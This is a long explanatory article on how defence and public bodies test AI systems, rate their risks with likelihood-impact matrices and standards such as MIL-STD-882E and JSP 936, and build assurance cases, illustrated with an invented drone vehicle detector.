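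False alarms need a limit too. If an operator takes 20 seconds to dismiss each one, 30 an hour take up ten minutes and 120 take up forty. Suppose that at 120 an hour, operators confirm in time only 60% of the vehicles the detector flags and spot only 10% of those it misses. Even if the detector flagged 95% of vehicles, operators would report 57.5% of them (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05), which is fewer than they would report without AI. The brigade therefore sets a limit of 30 false alarms an hour, and the detector stays within it at every stage.

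| Stage | Measure | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model on stored footage | Vehicles flagged | 85% | 91% |
| Model on the drone's computer | Vehicles flagged | 85% | 86% |
| Operators in a simulator | Flagged vehicles confirmed in time | 90% | 84%, then 92% after a display change |
| Exercise against crews who hide | Vehicles reported in time | 80% | 77.5% (93 of 120) |
| Six months after fielding | Vehicles flagged in a checked sample | 83% | 79% (158 of 200) |

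Compressing the model lowers its score by five points, but it still passes. In the simulator, operators then confirm only 84% of flagged vehicles in time, so they would report about 76% of all vehicles. No test of the model could have found this problem. The detector raises a new alarm whenever a vehicle comes out from behind a tree, and operators lose time on the repeats. Once the supplier merges these alarms, the confirmation rate rises to 92% and the expected share of vehicles reported rises to about 83%.

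In the exercise, operators reported 77.5% of the 120 vehicles in time. With so few vehicles, the margin of error is about 7.5 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be above or below the threshold. The results by terrain are more informative, since operators reported 66 of 75 vehicles in open country (88%) but only 27 of 45 in villages (60%). The official could approve the system for open country and send it back for more work on villages. A second exercise would be a sensible check first, because a pattern that testers notice only afterwards in a small sample may be partly luck.

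After fielding, analysts have to watch some of the recordings in full to find vehicles the detector missed. Six months later, they check a random sample containing 200 vehicles and find that the detector flagged 158, or 79%. If it still flagged 86% of vehicles overall, a result this low would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The result is also below the 83% that the mission requires. Operators go back to watching the whole picture while testers find out whether snow, new camouflage or a software update caused the drop.

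The calculation behind the 85% threshold was valid only if its assumptions about the operators were correct, and the simulator showed that one of those assumptions was wrong. A buyer who read only the first row of the table would have seen a comfortable pass.

### What developmental testers look for

In the guidebook, developmental testing is meant to characterise performance and risk, and to inform both the engineers and the officials who manage the purchase. Before there is a model to test, testers can help judge whether enough relevant data exist, whether the vehicle or aircraft can supply the power and cooling the model needs, and whether people could work with it as planned. The Department of Defense blames inadequate feasibility checks for some of its most expensive failed purchases.

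Testers then verify and validate the data. In verification, they check that the data are suitable for building and testing a model, with correct labels, enough variety and no sign of tampering. In validation, they check that the data suit the mission. A million accurately labelled frames of civilian traffic could pass verification but fail validation because they contain no armoured vehicles under trees. A data card, the equivalent of a model card for a dataset, should record where the data came from, when and why they were collected, how developers altered them and what limitations they have.

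The guidebook differs most from traditional testing in how it treats the worst case. Aircraft testers can measure performance at several heights and speeds and estimate what happens in between. They know from physics where to expect a sudden change, such as near the speed of sound. Testers of machine learning systems usually have no such theory. The brigade might test its detector at 500, 1,000 and 1,500 metres with good results, and never learn that it fails at 1,200 metres when a low sun casts long shadows. According to the department, the standard statistical methods tend to overestimate how predictable these systems are.

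It therefore expects testers to characterise average and worst-case performance separately, often by different methods. A conventional test plan may be enough for the average. For the worst case, testers search for failures, using each result to choose the next test. If low sun reduces the hit rate, they try a lower sun, then a lower sun with a dark vehicle. Automated tools can run this search, but they need an accredited simulator and cannot find failures that the simulator cannot reproduce. In some cases, mathematical analysis of the trained model can also establish an upper limit on its errors.

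Designers who cannot accept the worst case may add runtime assurance, which pairs the machine learning model with a simpler, more dependable alternative and a monitor that switches between the two during operation. The alternative can also be a person. On the drone, the monitor might detect that a snowy picture looks unlike anything in the training data and alert the operator to search it by eye.

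The extra protection must be tested too. Testers must measure how reliably the monitor recognises a picture the detector can't handle, how quickly it switches to the alternative, and how well the alternative does the job. If the alternative is a person, they must also check for inattention, fatigue and slow responses, because an operator who has relied on the alarms for four hours may not be ready to take over within seconds.

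### What reaches the decision maker

The guidebook does not reduce these findings to a single score. The department expects that describing a machine learning system's reliability may require giving decision makers more information than they usually receive. Mean time between failures is too simple a measure, because software does not wear out and the timing and size of a model's errors are unpredictable. The department wants new measures of reliability, and wants programmes to keep the whole history of results.

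More information is not always easier to use, and the guidebook acknowledges that it is hard to describe a model's weak spots concisely. For the brigade's drone, a useful summary might give the average hit rate, the worst conditions the testers found, and the effect of each on the mission. An official who doesn't understand the model can still act on "86% overall, 40% in low sun, do not use before nine in the morning in winter".

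The department uses an Integrated Decision Support Key to link each upcoming decision to the information it needs and the tests that will supply that information. The department also envisages dashboards that update in near real time. Test findings can feed into the independent technical risk assessments that the law requires. These assessments examine whether the chosen technique can meet all the goals at once, whether people can work with it, whether small changes in input disrupt it, and how well it performs in varied conditions.

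The department also treats a detailed model card as a good sign about the supplier's performance and the maturity of its processes. But the card is only weak evidence about the model, since a careful company can document a poor detector thoroughly.

Autonomous weapons face two reviews under a separate directive. Before formal development begins, a panel must verify that the design lets commanders exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, and that the test plans are adequate for the possible consequences of an unintended attack. Before fielding, a second review checks that the testing is complete. The programme must also show that it can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This requirement is unusual for a weapon, and it makes sense only if the department expects some faults to appear in service.

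### Rules for operational testers

The US Department of Defense's operational testing manual took effect in December 2024 and covers AI systems bought through any of the department's acquisition routes. Testers begin with two assessments, one to decide how much testing the risks justify and another of the risks to the mission. Together, these cover risks to the user, the purchase programme, the outcome of the mission and wider military operations, and the risk that the tests fail to meet their objectives.

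Testers must describe these risks and quantify them "where possible". The manual provides no formula or scale for doing so, but it requires testers to evaluate the consequences of potential errors and weaknesses, which ties the amount of testing to how the system will be used. The phrase "where possible" lets testers use judgement when nobody has a credible probability, but two test teams could then describe the same risk in different terms.

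Each programme's test strategy must include model measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, and explain how the team will derive further measures from the mission. It must also list the measures that testers will repeat once the system is in service, as sensors, data and threats change. The department wants testers to have access to the supplier's training data, model parameters and training settings, in enough detail to check the supplier's results. A programme manager who leaves this access out of the contract may have no right to it later.

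Under the manual, testers must also measure whether the test itself is adequate, using criteria they define in advance. The manual's examples include how far the test data differ from the training data, and whether combinations of features in the test data match those in the field. The brigade's test set might include plenty of snow and villages but no snowy villages, and checking each feature separately would not reveal the gap.

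Under the manual's approach, the test set that developers never see grows more comprehensive over time. This makes the test more realistic but makes results harder to compare over time. If the detector scores 88% one year and 84% the next on a larger, harder set, it may not have become worse. Testers can check by running the detector's old version on the new set, if someone has kept that version. Combat-style testing adds deliberate attacks, including poisoned data and attempts to deceive the model or extract information from it.

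The programme manager must set criteria that trigger new operational tests after fielding. Testers support automatic alerts, a way to disengage the system, and a way to return to an earlier version if performance falls. They must also make changes in the incoming data quick to detect. The manual leaves the trigger values to each programme, which is consistent with basing measures on the mission but relies heavily on the people who write the plan. The Pentagon's operational test office, whose staff the department cut in 2025, must approve exceptions for the programmes under closest oversight.

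### An invented targeting programme

Good guidance helps only if the team planning a purchase finds it in time. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines this problem by tracing an invented programme through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's main route for buying software. The pathway dates from 2020, and its planning phase is followed by rapid cycles of development and delivery.

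The invented system combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets, and a human makes the final decision. It has to run near the front line, where communications are unreliable. For comparison, Lugo and Davis took a conventional flight-planning program through the same steps. If both systems ran into the same gap, the pathway itself was probably vague. A gap that affected only the targeting system would point to a problem with AI.

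They divided the work into five concerns and recorded which documents the rules required from each programme and what those documents had to contain. Guidance counted as explicit if it gave a direct instruction, a responsible person, a trigger or specific content. It counted as partial if it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and absent if it offered nothing meaningful.

| Concern | Guidance for the targeting system | Main gap |
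|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | No minimum standard for data origins, label quality or versions |
| Assurance and testing | Explicit | AI-specific advice is in supplementary documents |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data and model |
| Management in service | Partial | No clear triggers for detecting drift or retraining |
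| Human oversight | Partial | No dedicated document or review point |

The guidance was generally sufficient for the flight planner under all five concerns. The planner's inputs, such as weather reports and aircraft data, already had owners and update schedules, and it always produced the same route from the same inputs. The targeting system needed labelled training data that would still be usable years later, and its performance could fall without anyone changing the software.

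Testing received the only explicit rating, and only because Lugo and Davis counted the CDAO frameworks along with the pathway's own rules. A team that overlooked the frameworks might test a changeable model as if it were ordinary software. The traceability gap could be just as harmful. If the targeting system began to recommend the wrong vehicles, investigators might not be able to tell whether the cause was a software fault, poisoned data or a compromised model.

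The best guidance on managing AI systems in service came from outside the department, in an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. It recommends that agencies control their own test data and set performance standards that each new version must meet before deployment, but it provides no baseline for recognising drift and no threshold for retraining. Lugo and Davis propose an AI branch of the pathway, whose planning documents would have to state the triggers for monitoring, retraining, returning to an earlier version and renewed approval.

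These ratings depend on the judgement of one author, who had experience of defence purchasing and did all the coding, so the study does not measure whether another expert would have agreed. It also looks at written rules for an invented case, and a capable programme office might fill the gaps without being told to.

The study's list of governing policies also leaves out DoD Manual 5000.101 and the developmental testing guidebook. Including the manual would narrow the gap on drift, because it requires the programme manager to set criteria for retesting after fielding. It probably would not close the gap, because the manual does not specify what those criteria should be. The omission supports the study's broader criticism, since a programme team searching the same scattered policies could easily miss the manual too.

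Section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to form a cross-functional team on AI model assessment and oversight, and to develop a common assessment framework by June 2027. The framework could standardise the records suppliers hand over and the way testers count errors, making results easier to compare between programmes. A common pass mark would be harder to justify, because the number of vehicles a detector can acceptably miss depends on how the brigade uses it.

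## Risk ratings that multiply likelihood by impact

Measures designed for one mission are of little help to the board of a government department, which may oversee an AI tool for sorting benefit claims, an ageing payroll system and a late building project. The board can't afford to fix every problem, so it has to decide which matter most. A hit rate of 86% for the claims tool isn't enough to decide this, because it doesn't show how serious a miss would be.

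Many public bodies already compare different kinds of danger with a risk score, which combines ratings of a harm's likelihood and impact. Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, scores safety risks from 1 to 25 using the grid in its *General Aviation Policy Framework Appendix B*.

The reasons for rating AI on the same scale are mostly practical. The board can compare the claims tool with the payroll system, and can set one limit for both instead of negotiating a new one for each technology. When a score goes over the limit, a named owner has to reduce the risk or ask for an exception. Because the score includes consequences, the same software can score low for mapping traffic and high for choosing targets. A team can also estimate the score before there is a model to test, when little has been spent on the project. Without a way to rate AI risks, a board may refuse them all, including those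 worth taking.

### The UK government's toolkit

The UK government published its *AI Risk Management Toolkit* on 8 September 2026 for teams that design, buy or run AI systems. It applies the risk processes in *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the framework that departments already use for other risks.

A team first lists what could go wrong under nine headings: finance, legal compliance, transparency, fairness, accountability, redress, technical robustness, security, and people and the environment. It then scores the likelihood and the impact of each risk from 1 to 5. Financial loss and downtime are the easiest entries in the impact table to measure.

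| Level | Likelihood | Probability | Impact | Financial loss | Downtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rare | under 5% | Negligible | under £10,000 | under 1 hour |
| 2 | Unlikely | 5–20% | Minor | £10,000–£50,000 | 1–4 hours |
| 3 | Possible | 20–50% | Moderate | £50,000–£200,000 | 4–8 hours |
| 4 | Likely | 50–80% | Major | £200,000–£1 million | 8–24 hours |
| 5 | Almost certain | over 80% | Catastrophic | over £1 million | over 24 hours |

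The risk score is the likelihood level multiplied by the impact level. A 30% chance that the claims tool fails for six hours scores 3 × 3, or 9. The team enters the levels in a spreadsheet workbook, which calculates the score and records the planned treatment. A department can use its existing risk register instead, provided it tracks the risks, their treatments and their owners. A monitoring dashboard then summarises the system's risks and shows the chances of different degrees of success and failure, which can be no more precise than the team's estimates.

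Teams may also weight a score by the importance of the risk. A department that cares especially about fairness might multiply its fairness risk scores by 1.5, turning a 10 into a 15. If one failure could have several outcomes, the team can either take a weighted average of their impacts or use the worst one. For example, if an unlikely failure, with a likelihood of 2, could have an impact of 5 or 2, an equally weighted average gives a score of 7, while the worst case gives 10. Two teams could therefore follow the guidance correctly and report different scores for the same risk.

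Senior leaders compare the results with the department's risk appetite, which has five levels: averse, minimal, cautious, open and eager. The government wants these levels to be clearly defined and measurable, but its sample definitions use words rather than numbers. For instance, a department that is "cautious" about legal risk accepts projects with little chance of a successful legal challenge. The department still has to decide whether that means a score of 4, 6 or 8.

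*Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a draft from the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), a government technology body, draws on the toolkit and attempts a more measurable version. It sets four risk tiers, with minimum accuracy rising from 70% in the lowest to 95% in the highest, and lists events that should pause a service. The draft has little authority so far, since CDDO's *AI Technology Enablement* page, which links to such a model, is marked as an alpha version and not an official government page. Its accuracy minimums also share the weakness of any common pass mark, because two services in the same tier may tolerate different error rates.

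The toolkit's impact table has no level for deaths or injuries, which is its largest gap for defence buyers. The table measures harm to staff by turnover, absence, training costs and morale, and harm to the public mainly by delays, complaints and cost. "People and the environment" is one of the nine headings, so a team should list a possible injury, but the team must then consult experts and choose an impact score itself. Even if the team gives a fatal accident a 5, a 25-hour outage gets the same impact score.

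### What equal scores can hide

Expected loss, the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, shows how much information the bands discard. Suppose the claims tool has two financial risks that both score 10, one with a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 5, and the other with a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 2.

The expected loss from the likely but minor risk is between £8,000 (80% of £10,000) and £50,000 (100% of £50,000). The expected loss from the unlikely catastrophe is at least £50,000 (5% of £1 million), with no maximum because the top impact band has no upper limit. For example, a 10% chance of losing £10 million has an expected loss of £1 million, about 37 times the £27,000 expected from a 90% chance of losing £30,000. A board that sorted its risk register by score would still rank the two equally.

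The lowest likelihood band causes a bigger problem. A 4% chance of catastrophe and a one-in-a-million chance both count as "rare" and score 5. If the catastrophe would cost £10 million, the expected loss is £400,000 in the first case and £10 in the second. An almost certain loss of less than £10,000 also scores 5. A department running 25 independent projects, each with a 4% chance of catastrophe, would have about a 64% chance of at least one, but the risk on each project would score 5, the lowest possible score for a catastrophe.

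The bands also don't specify a time period. A 4% chance per year grows to about 34% over ten years if the yearly risk stays constant. The team could honestly call the same risk "rare" over one year and score it 5, or call it "possible" over ten years and score it 15.

Narrower bands at the bottom would help. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) lists the bands of the UK's National Risk Register as under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%. On that scale, a 4% chance is at level 3 and a one-in-a-million chance is at level 1, so with an impact of 5 they would score 15 and 5. The scale still puts one in a thousand and one in a million at the same level, although the difference matters for a system that could kill someone.

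### How the US military rates hazards

The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), explicitly includes deaths in its severity ratings. A hazard is catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost at least $10 million. It is critical if it could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million, and marginal if it could cause a lost working day or cost at least $100,000. Less severe hazards are negligible.

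Engineers combine the severity with one of five probability levels and look up the result in a table instead of multiplying.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

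A sixth level, "eliminated", is only for hazards that no longer exist, so a hazard cannot be rated "eliminated" because of training or protective equipment. "Improbable" generally means less than one in a million. A 4% chance of a death is therefore at least "remote", which makes the risk at least serious. The UK toolkit would give the same chance its lowest likelihood rating.

The rating determines who may accept the risk. *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference briefing (Gill, 2012), sets out the policy at the time. A programme manager could accept low and medium risks, a more senior programme executive officer had to accept serious ones, and only the head of acquisition for the service or agency could accept high ones. For serious and high risks, a representative of the users also had to formally concur, although the accepting official could still reject the risk. Each acceptance covered one configuration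 of the system in stated conditions, and if the risk level rose, a new acceptance was required before people could continue to be exposed. Under this policy, the supplier of the brigade's drone would not be able to rely on last year's signature after replacing the detector.

The standard also ranks the ways of reducing a risk. Designers should remove the hazard if they can. Otherwise they should, in order of preference, change the design, add safety devices, add warnings, or rely on procedures and training. They should avoid relying on procedures and training alone for catastrophic and critical hazards. The UK toolkit's suggestions for poor accuracy include telling users that they rely on the outputs at their own risk and must check them. That could lower the risk score without making the software any less error-prone.

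The latest edition of the standard is Change 1, the US Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). DeLuca and Vega (2024) wrote in *MIL-STD-882E*, a Pentagon briefing, that the change dealt with civilian harm. A working group had also found 62 gaps in the standard and was considering two further editions, 882F and 882G. A US Air Force supplement of May 2026 still referred to Change 1.

### Rating software by what it controls

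Like Britain's military aviation regulator, the US Department of Defense does not rely on failure probabilities to rate software. It says the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine, because most software is specific to its application and has no comparable record.

Engineers rate software by the severity of the possible accident and by how much control the software has. The most demanding of the five control categories covers software that acts on its own, leaving no chance for anyone or anything to intervene before an accident. The other four, in descending order, cover software that leaves time for an independent safeguard to act, software that needs a person to complete a command and has several backups, software that only informs an operator, and software with no effect on safety.

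If the brigade's detector only helps an analyst who would be safe without it, it belongs in the informing category. If the drone uses the same detector to steer itself into a target and nobody can stop it, the detector moves to the top category and needs more checks, even though its hit rate is the same. If an accident could be fatal, the informing version needs analysis of its requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing. The autonomous version also needs analysis of its detailed design and code.

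If the team skips the required work for the autonomous version, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager then has to pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of a high risk. Missing evidence therefore makes the rating worse, whereas under the UK toolkit a team without evidence can still enter a 1 for likelihood if its experts think that is right.

This method shows how much checking the software needs, not how safe it is. It also suits conventional code better than machine learning, because an engineer can read the code that runs a neural network without learning much about when the network will make a mistake.

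### The Pentagon's guide to AI risk

The US Department of Defense's *Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR)* also uses likelihood and impact to rate risks. It is voluntary, and the department does not intend its questions to determine whether a system is approved or rejected. Teams sort risks into social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability factors. They should address data problems first, because later safeguards depend on the data, followed by infrastructure, security, accountability, resources and the operation of the model.

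Probability has four bands, from "very unlikely" (up to about 20%) to "very likely" (above about 80%), and consequences range from minor to extreme. In one example, a mitigation reduces the probability of an extreme risk from likely to very unlikely, which lowers its score from 12 to 4. The lowest band is even wider than the UK toolkit's, so an extreme risk with a 19% chance also scores 4.

Unlike the toolkit's basic method, the guide's method adds up the scores within each factor. If one AI system depends on another, the team adds a percentage of the other system's total. With a dependency of 30%, a total of 7 for the other system adds 2.1. The decision maker sets the limits. In a sample policy, every risk must score below 6, each factor must total less than 30, and there must be no risk of harm to people or the environment, which is a condition few weapons could meet.

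The totals depend on how the team divides its list of risks. Eight risks that score 4 each add up to 32 and exceed the sample limit, but the team could pass by merging two of them into one that also scores 4, which lowers the total to 28. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, part of its ASEMS guidance, warns of the opposite practice, "accident splitting", in which analysts divide one accident into several so that each appears less risky.

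### Cox's critique and the replies

These ratings come from grids called risk matrices. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) makes the best-known case against them. It shows that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. A matrix can give the same rating to very different risks, as with the two scores of 10, and can even rate the smaller risk higher. Two people can also give opposite ratings to the same risk, because there is no objective way to assign uncertain consequences to a single severity category.

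Cox's most serious criticism is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when severe hazards are rarer than mild ones. Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, the matrix divides each at 0.5, and frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with a severity of 0.35 has a frequency of 0.4 and is rated low because it is low on both axes. A hazard with a severity of 0.65 has a frequency of 0.1 and is rated medium because its severity is high. Yet the first hazard's risk (frequency times severity) is 0.14, and the second's is only 0.065. In this example, every hazard rated medium has a lower risk than every hazard rated low, so the matrix ranks all such pairs wrongly, while a coin toss would rank about half of them correctly.

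The toolkit's scores can also misdirect spending. For example, spending £100,000 to cut the chance of a £10 million loss from 4% to 1% would save an expected £300,000 but leave the score at 5. Spending the same amount to cut the chance of a £40,000 loss from 90% to 70% would save an expected £8,000 and lower the score from 10 to 8. A manager whose bonus depended on lower scores would choose the second project, even though it saves far less.

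*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) lists 24 such problems and recommends fully quantitative methods instead. One problem is that numbers on an ordinal scale show order but not distance, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. In the UK toolkit, an impact score of 5 is two and a half times a score of 2, but the loss it represents is at least 20 times as large.

Defenders reply that nobody should use a matrix alone. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. Talbot values matrices because they get people to discuss risks and focus on the worst ones, and thinks the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. This argument supports using a matrix in a workshop more strongly than it supports sending the score to a board that wasn't part of the discussion.

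Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested the critique on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread. The more severe infections were indeed much rarer. Calculated risks within the "low" category differed by a factor of 1,000, but infections with the higher rating still had higher calculated risks. The reversal that Cox predicted appeared only after the researchers added four invented hazards. They concluded that organisations should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but should not let matrices drive them. The test was fairly undemanding because it included few hazards and none of the real ones reached the top categories.

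Better design can also reduce misreading. In two randomised online experiments with 2,699 people, Sutherland and colleagues found that a matrix was not always better than plain text. People understood the matrix better when its labels rose in the same way as the underlying scale, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. But clearer labels can't restore information lost by grouping values into bands.

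Cox and the defenders disagree less than the titles suggest, because Cox also concluded that people should use matrices with caution, not abandon them. Whether a matrix is suitable depends largely on the decision. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends matrices for an early sort of safety issues and for choosing how senior an approver must be. It advises against using them to judge absolute risk or to check whether a system has met a numerical target. It also warns that a shared matrix may not allow meaningful comparisons between systems, because they may expose different numbers of people and have different numbers of possible accidents. This weakens the strongest argument for a shared scale. A board can reasonably use the scores to decide which projects to question first, but it needs the underlying probabilities and losses to decide which to fund.

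### Estimating likelihood with no history of failures

A new AI system usually has no failure record from which to estimate a probability. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* recommends combining historical data on the service, tests of the model, expert judgement, and trials with users while the service is in development. The suggested model measures include accuracy, precision, recall and BERTScore, which compares the meaning of generated text with that of a reference text. None of these measures gives the probability of harm, so a team also has to estimate how likely the model's errors are to cause it.

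Suppose an agency receives 20,000 letters a year from people in urgent need and uses a model to flag them. In tests, the model flags 98% of such letters, so it would miss 400 a year. If staff later catch 95% of the missed letters, 20 remain. If each of those has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 2%, which is "rare" and gives a score of 5.

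If staff catch only half the missed letters, 200 remain and the chance rises to about 18%. That counts as "unlikely", which doubles the score to 10. The chance is also about 18% if staff catch 95% but each remaining letter is ten times as dangerous as the team thought. In both cases the model's hit rate is still 98%.

The four kinds of evidence suit different steps in this calculation. Model tests supply the hit rate, and a trial can measure how many misses the staff catch. Historical data can help with the last step even though the model is new, because the agency may have records of what happened when people overlooked urgent letters. Experts have to fill whatever gaps remain. A large trial with no failures can lower the estimate further than a small one.

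The UK Ministry of Defence warns that experts who know the matrix may, consciously or not, choose estimates that attract less scrutiny from management. An agency could reduce this bias by asking for probabilities before anyone converts them into levels. The ministry also suggests showing uncertainty with error bars. For the urgent letters, the team could report a chance of 2% to 18% and a score of 5 to 10. It could also tell the board that measuring how many missed letters the staff catch would narrow the range.

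## Measurements as evidence in a safety argument: the UK defence approach

The agency's score of 5 to 10 for its urgent letters depends on how many missed letters the staff catch, but a board that sees only the score cannot know that. Under UK defence policy, a buyer needs the reasoning behind a figure as well as the figure itself. A measure is evidence for a claim about a stated use. Someone has to explain why the measure supports the claim, and others must be able to challenge the explanation.

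The first reason for this approach is that a test result supports a decision only if other assumptions also hold. The brigade's detector flagged 86% of vehicles in stored footage when it ran on the drone's computer. An official can rely on the detector at the river crossing only if the footage resembles the crossing, the drone runs the version that was tested, operators act on the alarms, and the mission can succeed despite the vehicles the detector misses. Any of these assumptions can be false even if the 86% is accurate. A larger test on the same kind of footage would reduce the margin of error but wouldn't make any of them more likely to be true.

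Some useful evidence is qualitative. For example, the lack of a data link between the drone and a weapon may improve safety more than another five points on the hit rate, but it is hard to say how many points it should add to a composite score. A composite score also leaves out whatever nobody has tested, while in a written argument it is easier to spot a claim that has no evidence.

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, applies this thinking to all military AI. Confidence in a system must match the reliance people place on it, and the officials who own the risk must judge throughout the system's life whether the evidence is adequate. The document deliberately contains no scale of dependability. The ministry also refuses to list acceptable and unacceptable systems, because it thinks compliance depends on how a system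 does its job.

The ministry accepts that nobody may be able to explain an individual decision by a neural network, and says this makes testing critically important. Engineers can trace each requirement for ordinary software to the code that meets it. They often can't do this with machine learning, because no line of code contains, for example, the rule for recognising a lorry. They have to base the safety argument on the data, the training method and the test results instead.

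### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case sets out such an argument. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin of en route UK airspace* (2026) applies the method to a simulation of British air traffic and describes the usual parts of a case. A case begins with a top-level claim, such as "the system is sufficiently safe for its use case". The context states what the system is, who will use it and where. A strategy divides the argument into strands, for example one for each component. The team also lists its assumptions and justifies its reasoning. The evidence supports the lowest-level claims and may include test results, design documents and training records.

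A good safety case also contains the evidence against it. Engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt either a claim or a step in the argument. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the rationale for each defeater, the assumptions behind it and how badly it could damage the argument. The record matters most when the team dismisses a defeater, because a later reviewer can check why they did so and reopen the question if circumstances have changed.

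### A short case for the vehicle detector

Using the invented results from the brigade's earlier tests, the team might make the top-level claim that operators can safely use the detector to help them report vehicles approaching the crossing, in open country, in daylight and dusk, with the drone at 500 to 1,500 metres. The claim excludes villages, where operators reported only 60% of vehicles in time. It has four supporting claims.

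| Supporting claim | Evidence | Counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Operators report enough vehicles in time | Detector flagged 86% of vehicles in footage; operators reported 66 of 75 in the exercise | Hit rate falls to 40% in low sun |
| Nobody attacks a vehicle just because the detector marked it | No data link to weapons; orders require an operator to identify the vehicle by eye | Ambulances and armoured carriers get the same red box |
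| Operators cope when the detector fails | Simulator trial in which operators took over the search | The trial lasted 30 minutes, but shifts last four hours |
| Performance will hold up in service | Plan to check a sample of recordings every month | Nobody has the job of watching the recordings |

The hit rate is used only in the claim about reporting, and it is not enough to support that claim alone. The expected reporting rate is 83% of vehicles, above the 80% the commander needs, but it also depends on operators confirming 92% of flagged vehicles in time and spotting 30% of the others unaided. The exercise separately supports the claim, though its result of 88% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

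The counter-evidence about low sun is serious because a hit rate of 40% lowers the expected share to 0.92 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6, or about 55%. Analysts without the AI managed 60%, so the brigade might do better in those conditions with the detector switched off. The team could ask the supplier to fix the fault, or it could narrow the claim by forbidding use before nine in the morning in winter. The narrower claim would also be stronger, because if a tenth of the test vehicles appeared in low sun, the detector must have flagged about 91% of the rest to average 86% overall.

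Even a very high hit rate does not support the claim about attacks, because the detector marks ambulances and armoured carriers in the same way. The team needs a different test, such as showing operators a mix of marked civilian and military vehicles and counting how many civilian ones they report as military. A high hit rate may even weaken the claim that operators cope with failures, because operators who rarely see the detector fail get little practice at noticing failures.

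Some teams try to reduce the whole case to a number by attaching a probability to each claim. If the four claims are independent and the team is 90% confident in each, its confidence in all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Entering 95% instead raises the result to 81%. Few reviewers could show that 90% was right and 95% was wrong, so a supplier could get the higher result by being slightly more optimistic. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate such figures to create "an illusion of rigor".

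### Who approves a system under JSP 936

The directive applies from the first idea for a system to its disposal. It covers object detection, planning aids and language models used in personnel work, but excludes ordinary search engines and low-risk office tools. At the start of a project, the team must assess the ethical risk of each use, including physical harm and unfair treatment. It chooses one of five ratings based on both likelihood and impact.

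| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, a top civil servant, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the Investments Approvals Committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation concerned, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

The rating determines who must be convinced, but it doesn't set a pass mark for the system. The level doesn't depend on cost, so a cheap project can still go to a minister. For risks rated major or above, the team should also record why it chose AI over existing technology.

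Teams base the rating on the residual risk, which is the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. The order to identify vehicles by eye might lower the drone's rating from major to moderate, which would let the Army itself approve the drone. But the assurance case is supposed to establish whether tired operators obey that order. A team that is too hopeful about its safeguards will therefore face less senior scrutiny. An approver could guard against this by asking what the rating would be if the main safeguard failed.

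If an approved AI system is causing severe harm or presents a catastrophic risk, the organisation must safely stop using it until the risk can be managed. The organisation must also withdraw any system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

### Testing up to the boundary and beyond it

Much of the directive depends on the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to work. The ministry says nobody can expect AI to be reliable outside those conditions or guarantee that it will be error-free within them. Teams must therefore limit where, when or how a system works so that they can better estimate the remaining risk. The brigade's nine o'clock rule is one such limit. If a team buys a robot designed for civilian use, it must find out how military conditions differ and test for any loss of performance.

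Teams must set performance targets for the stated conditions and show that the system meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. If AI replaces people or older software, teams must consider whether the existing targets are still acceptable. They may then argue that the new system is at least as good overall. For the drone, the analysts' 60% would be the natural baseline. But an overall comparison can hide new kinds of failure, because a detector could beat the analysts on average and still miss every vehicle under netting.

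The ministry requires separate data for training, for the developers' own tests and for verification by a different team. The verification data should include cases inside the design domain, on its boundary and beyond it. Testers must cover the whole domain, including its boundary and realistic edge cases, and show that the system behaves safely outside it.

These requirements call for different measures. The drone's upper limit is 1,500 metres, so testers might fly it at 1,000, 1,450, 1,500, 1,550 and 2,000. Up to the limit, they would count the vehicles the detector flags. Above it, the hit rate matters less than whether the system warns the operator. A warning on 19 of 20 flights above 1,500 metres would be evidence of safe behaviour even if the detector found nothing. For some military systems, stopping is dangerous, so the team may have to show that the system can keep working in a reduced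 form.

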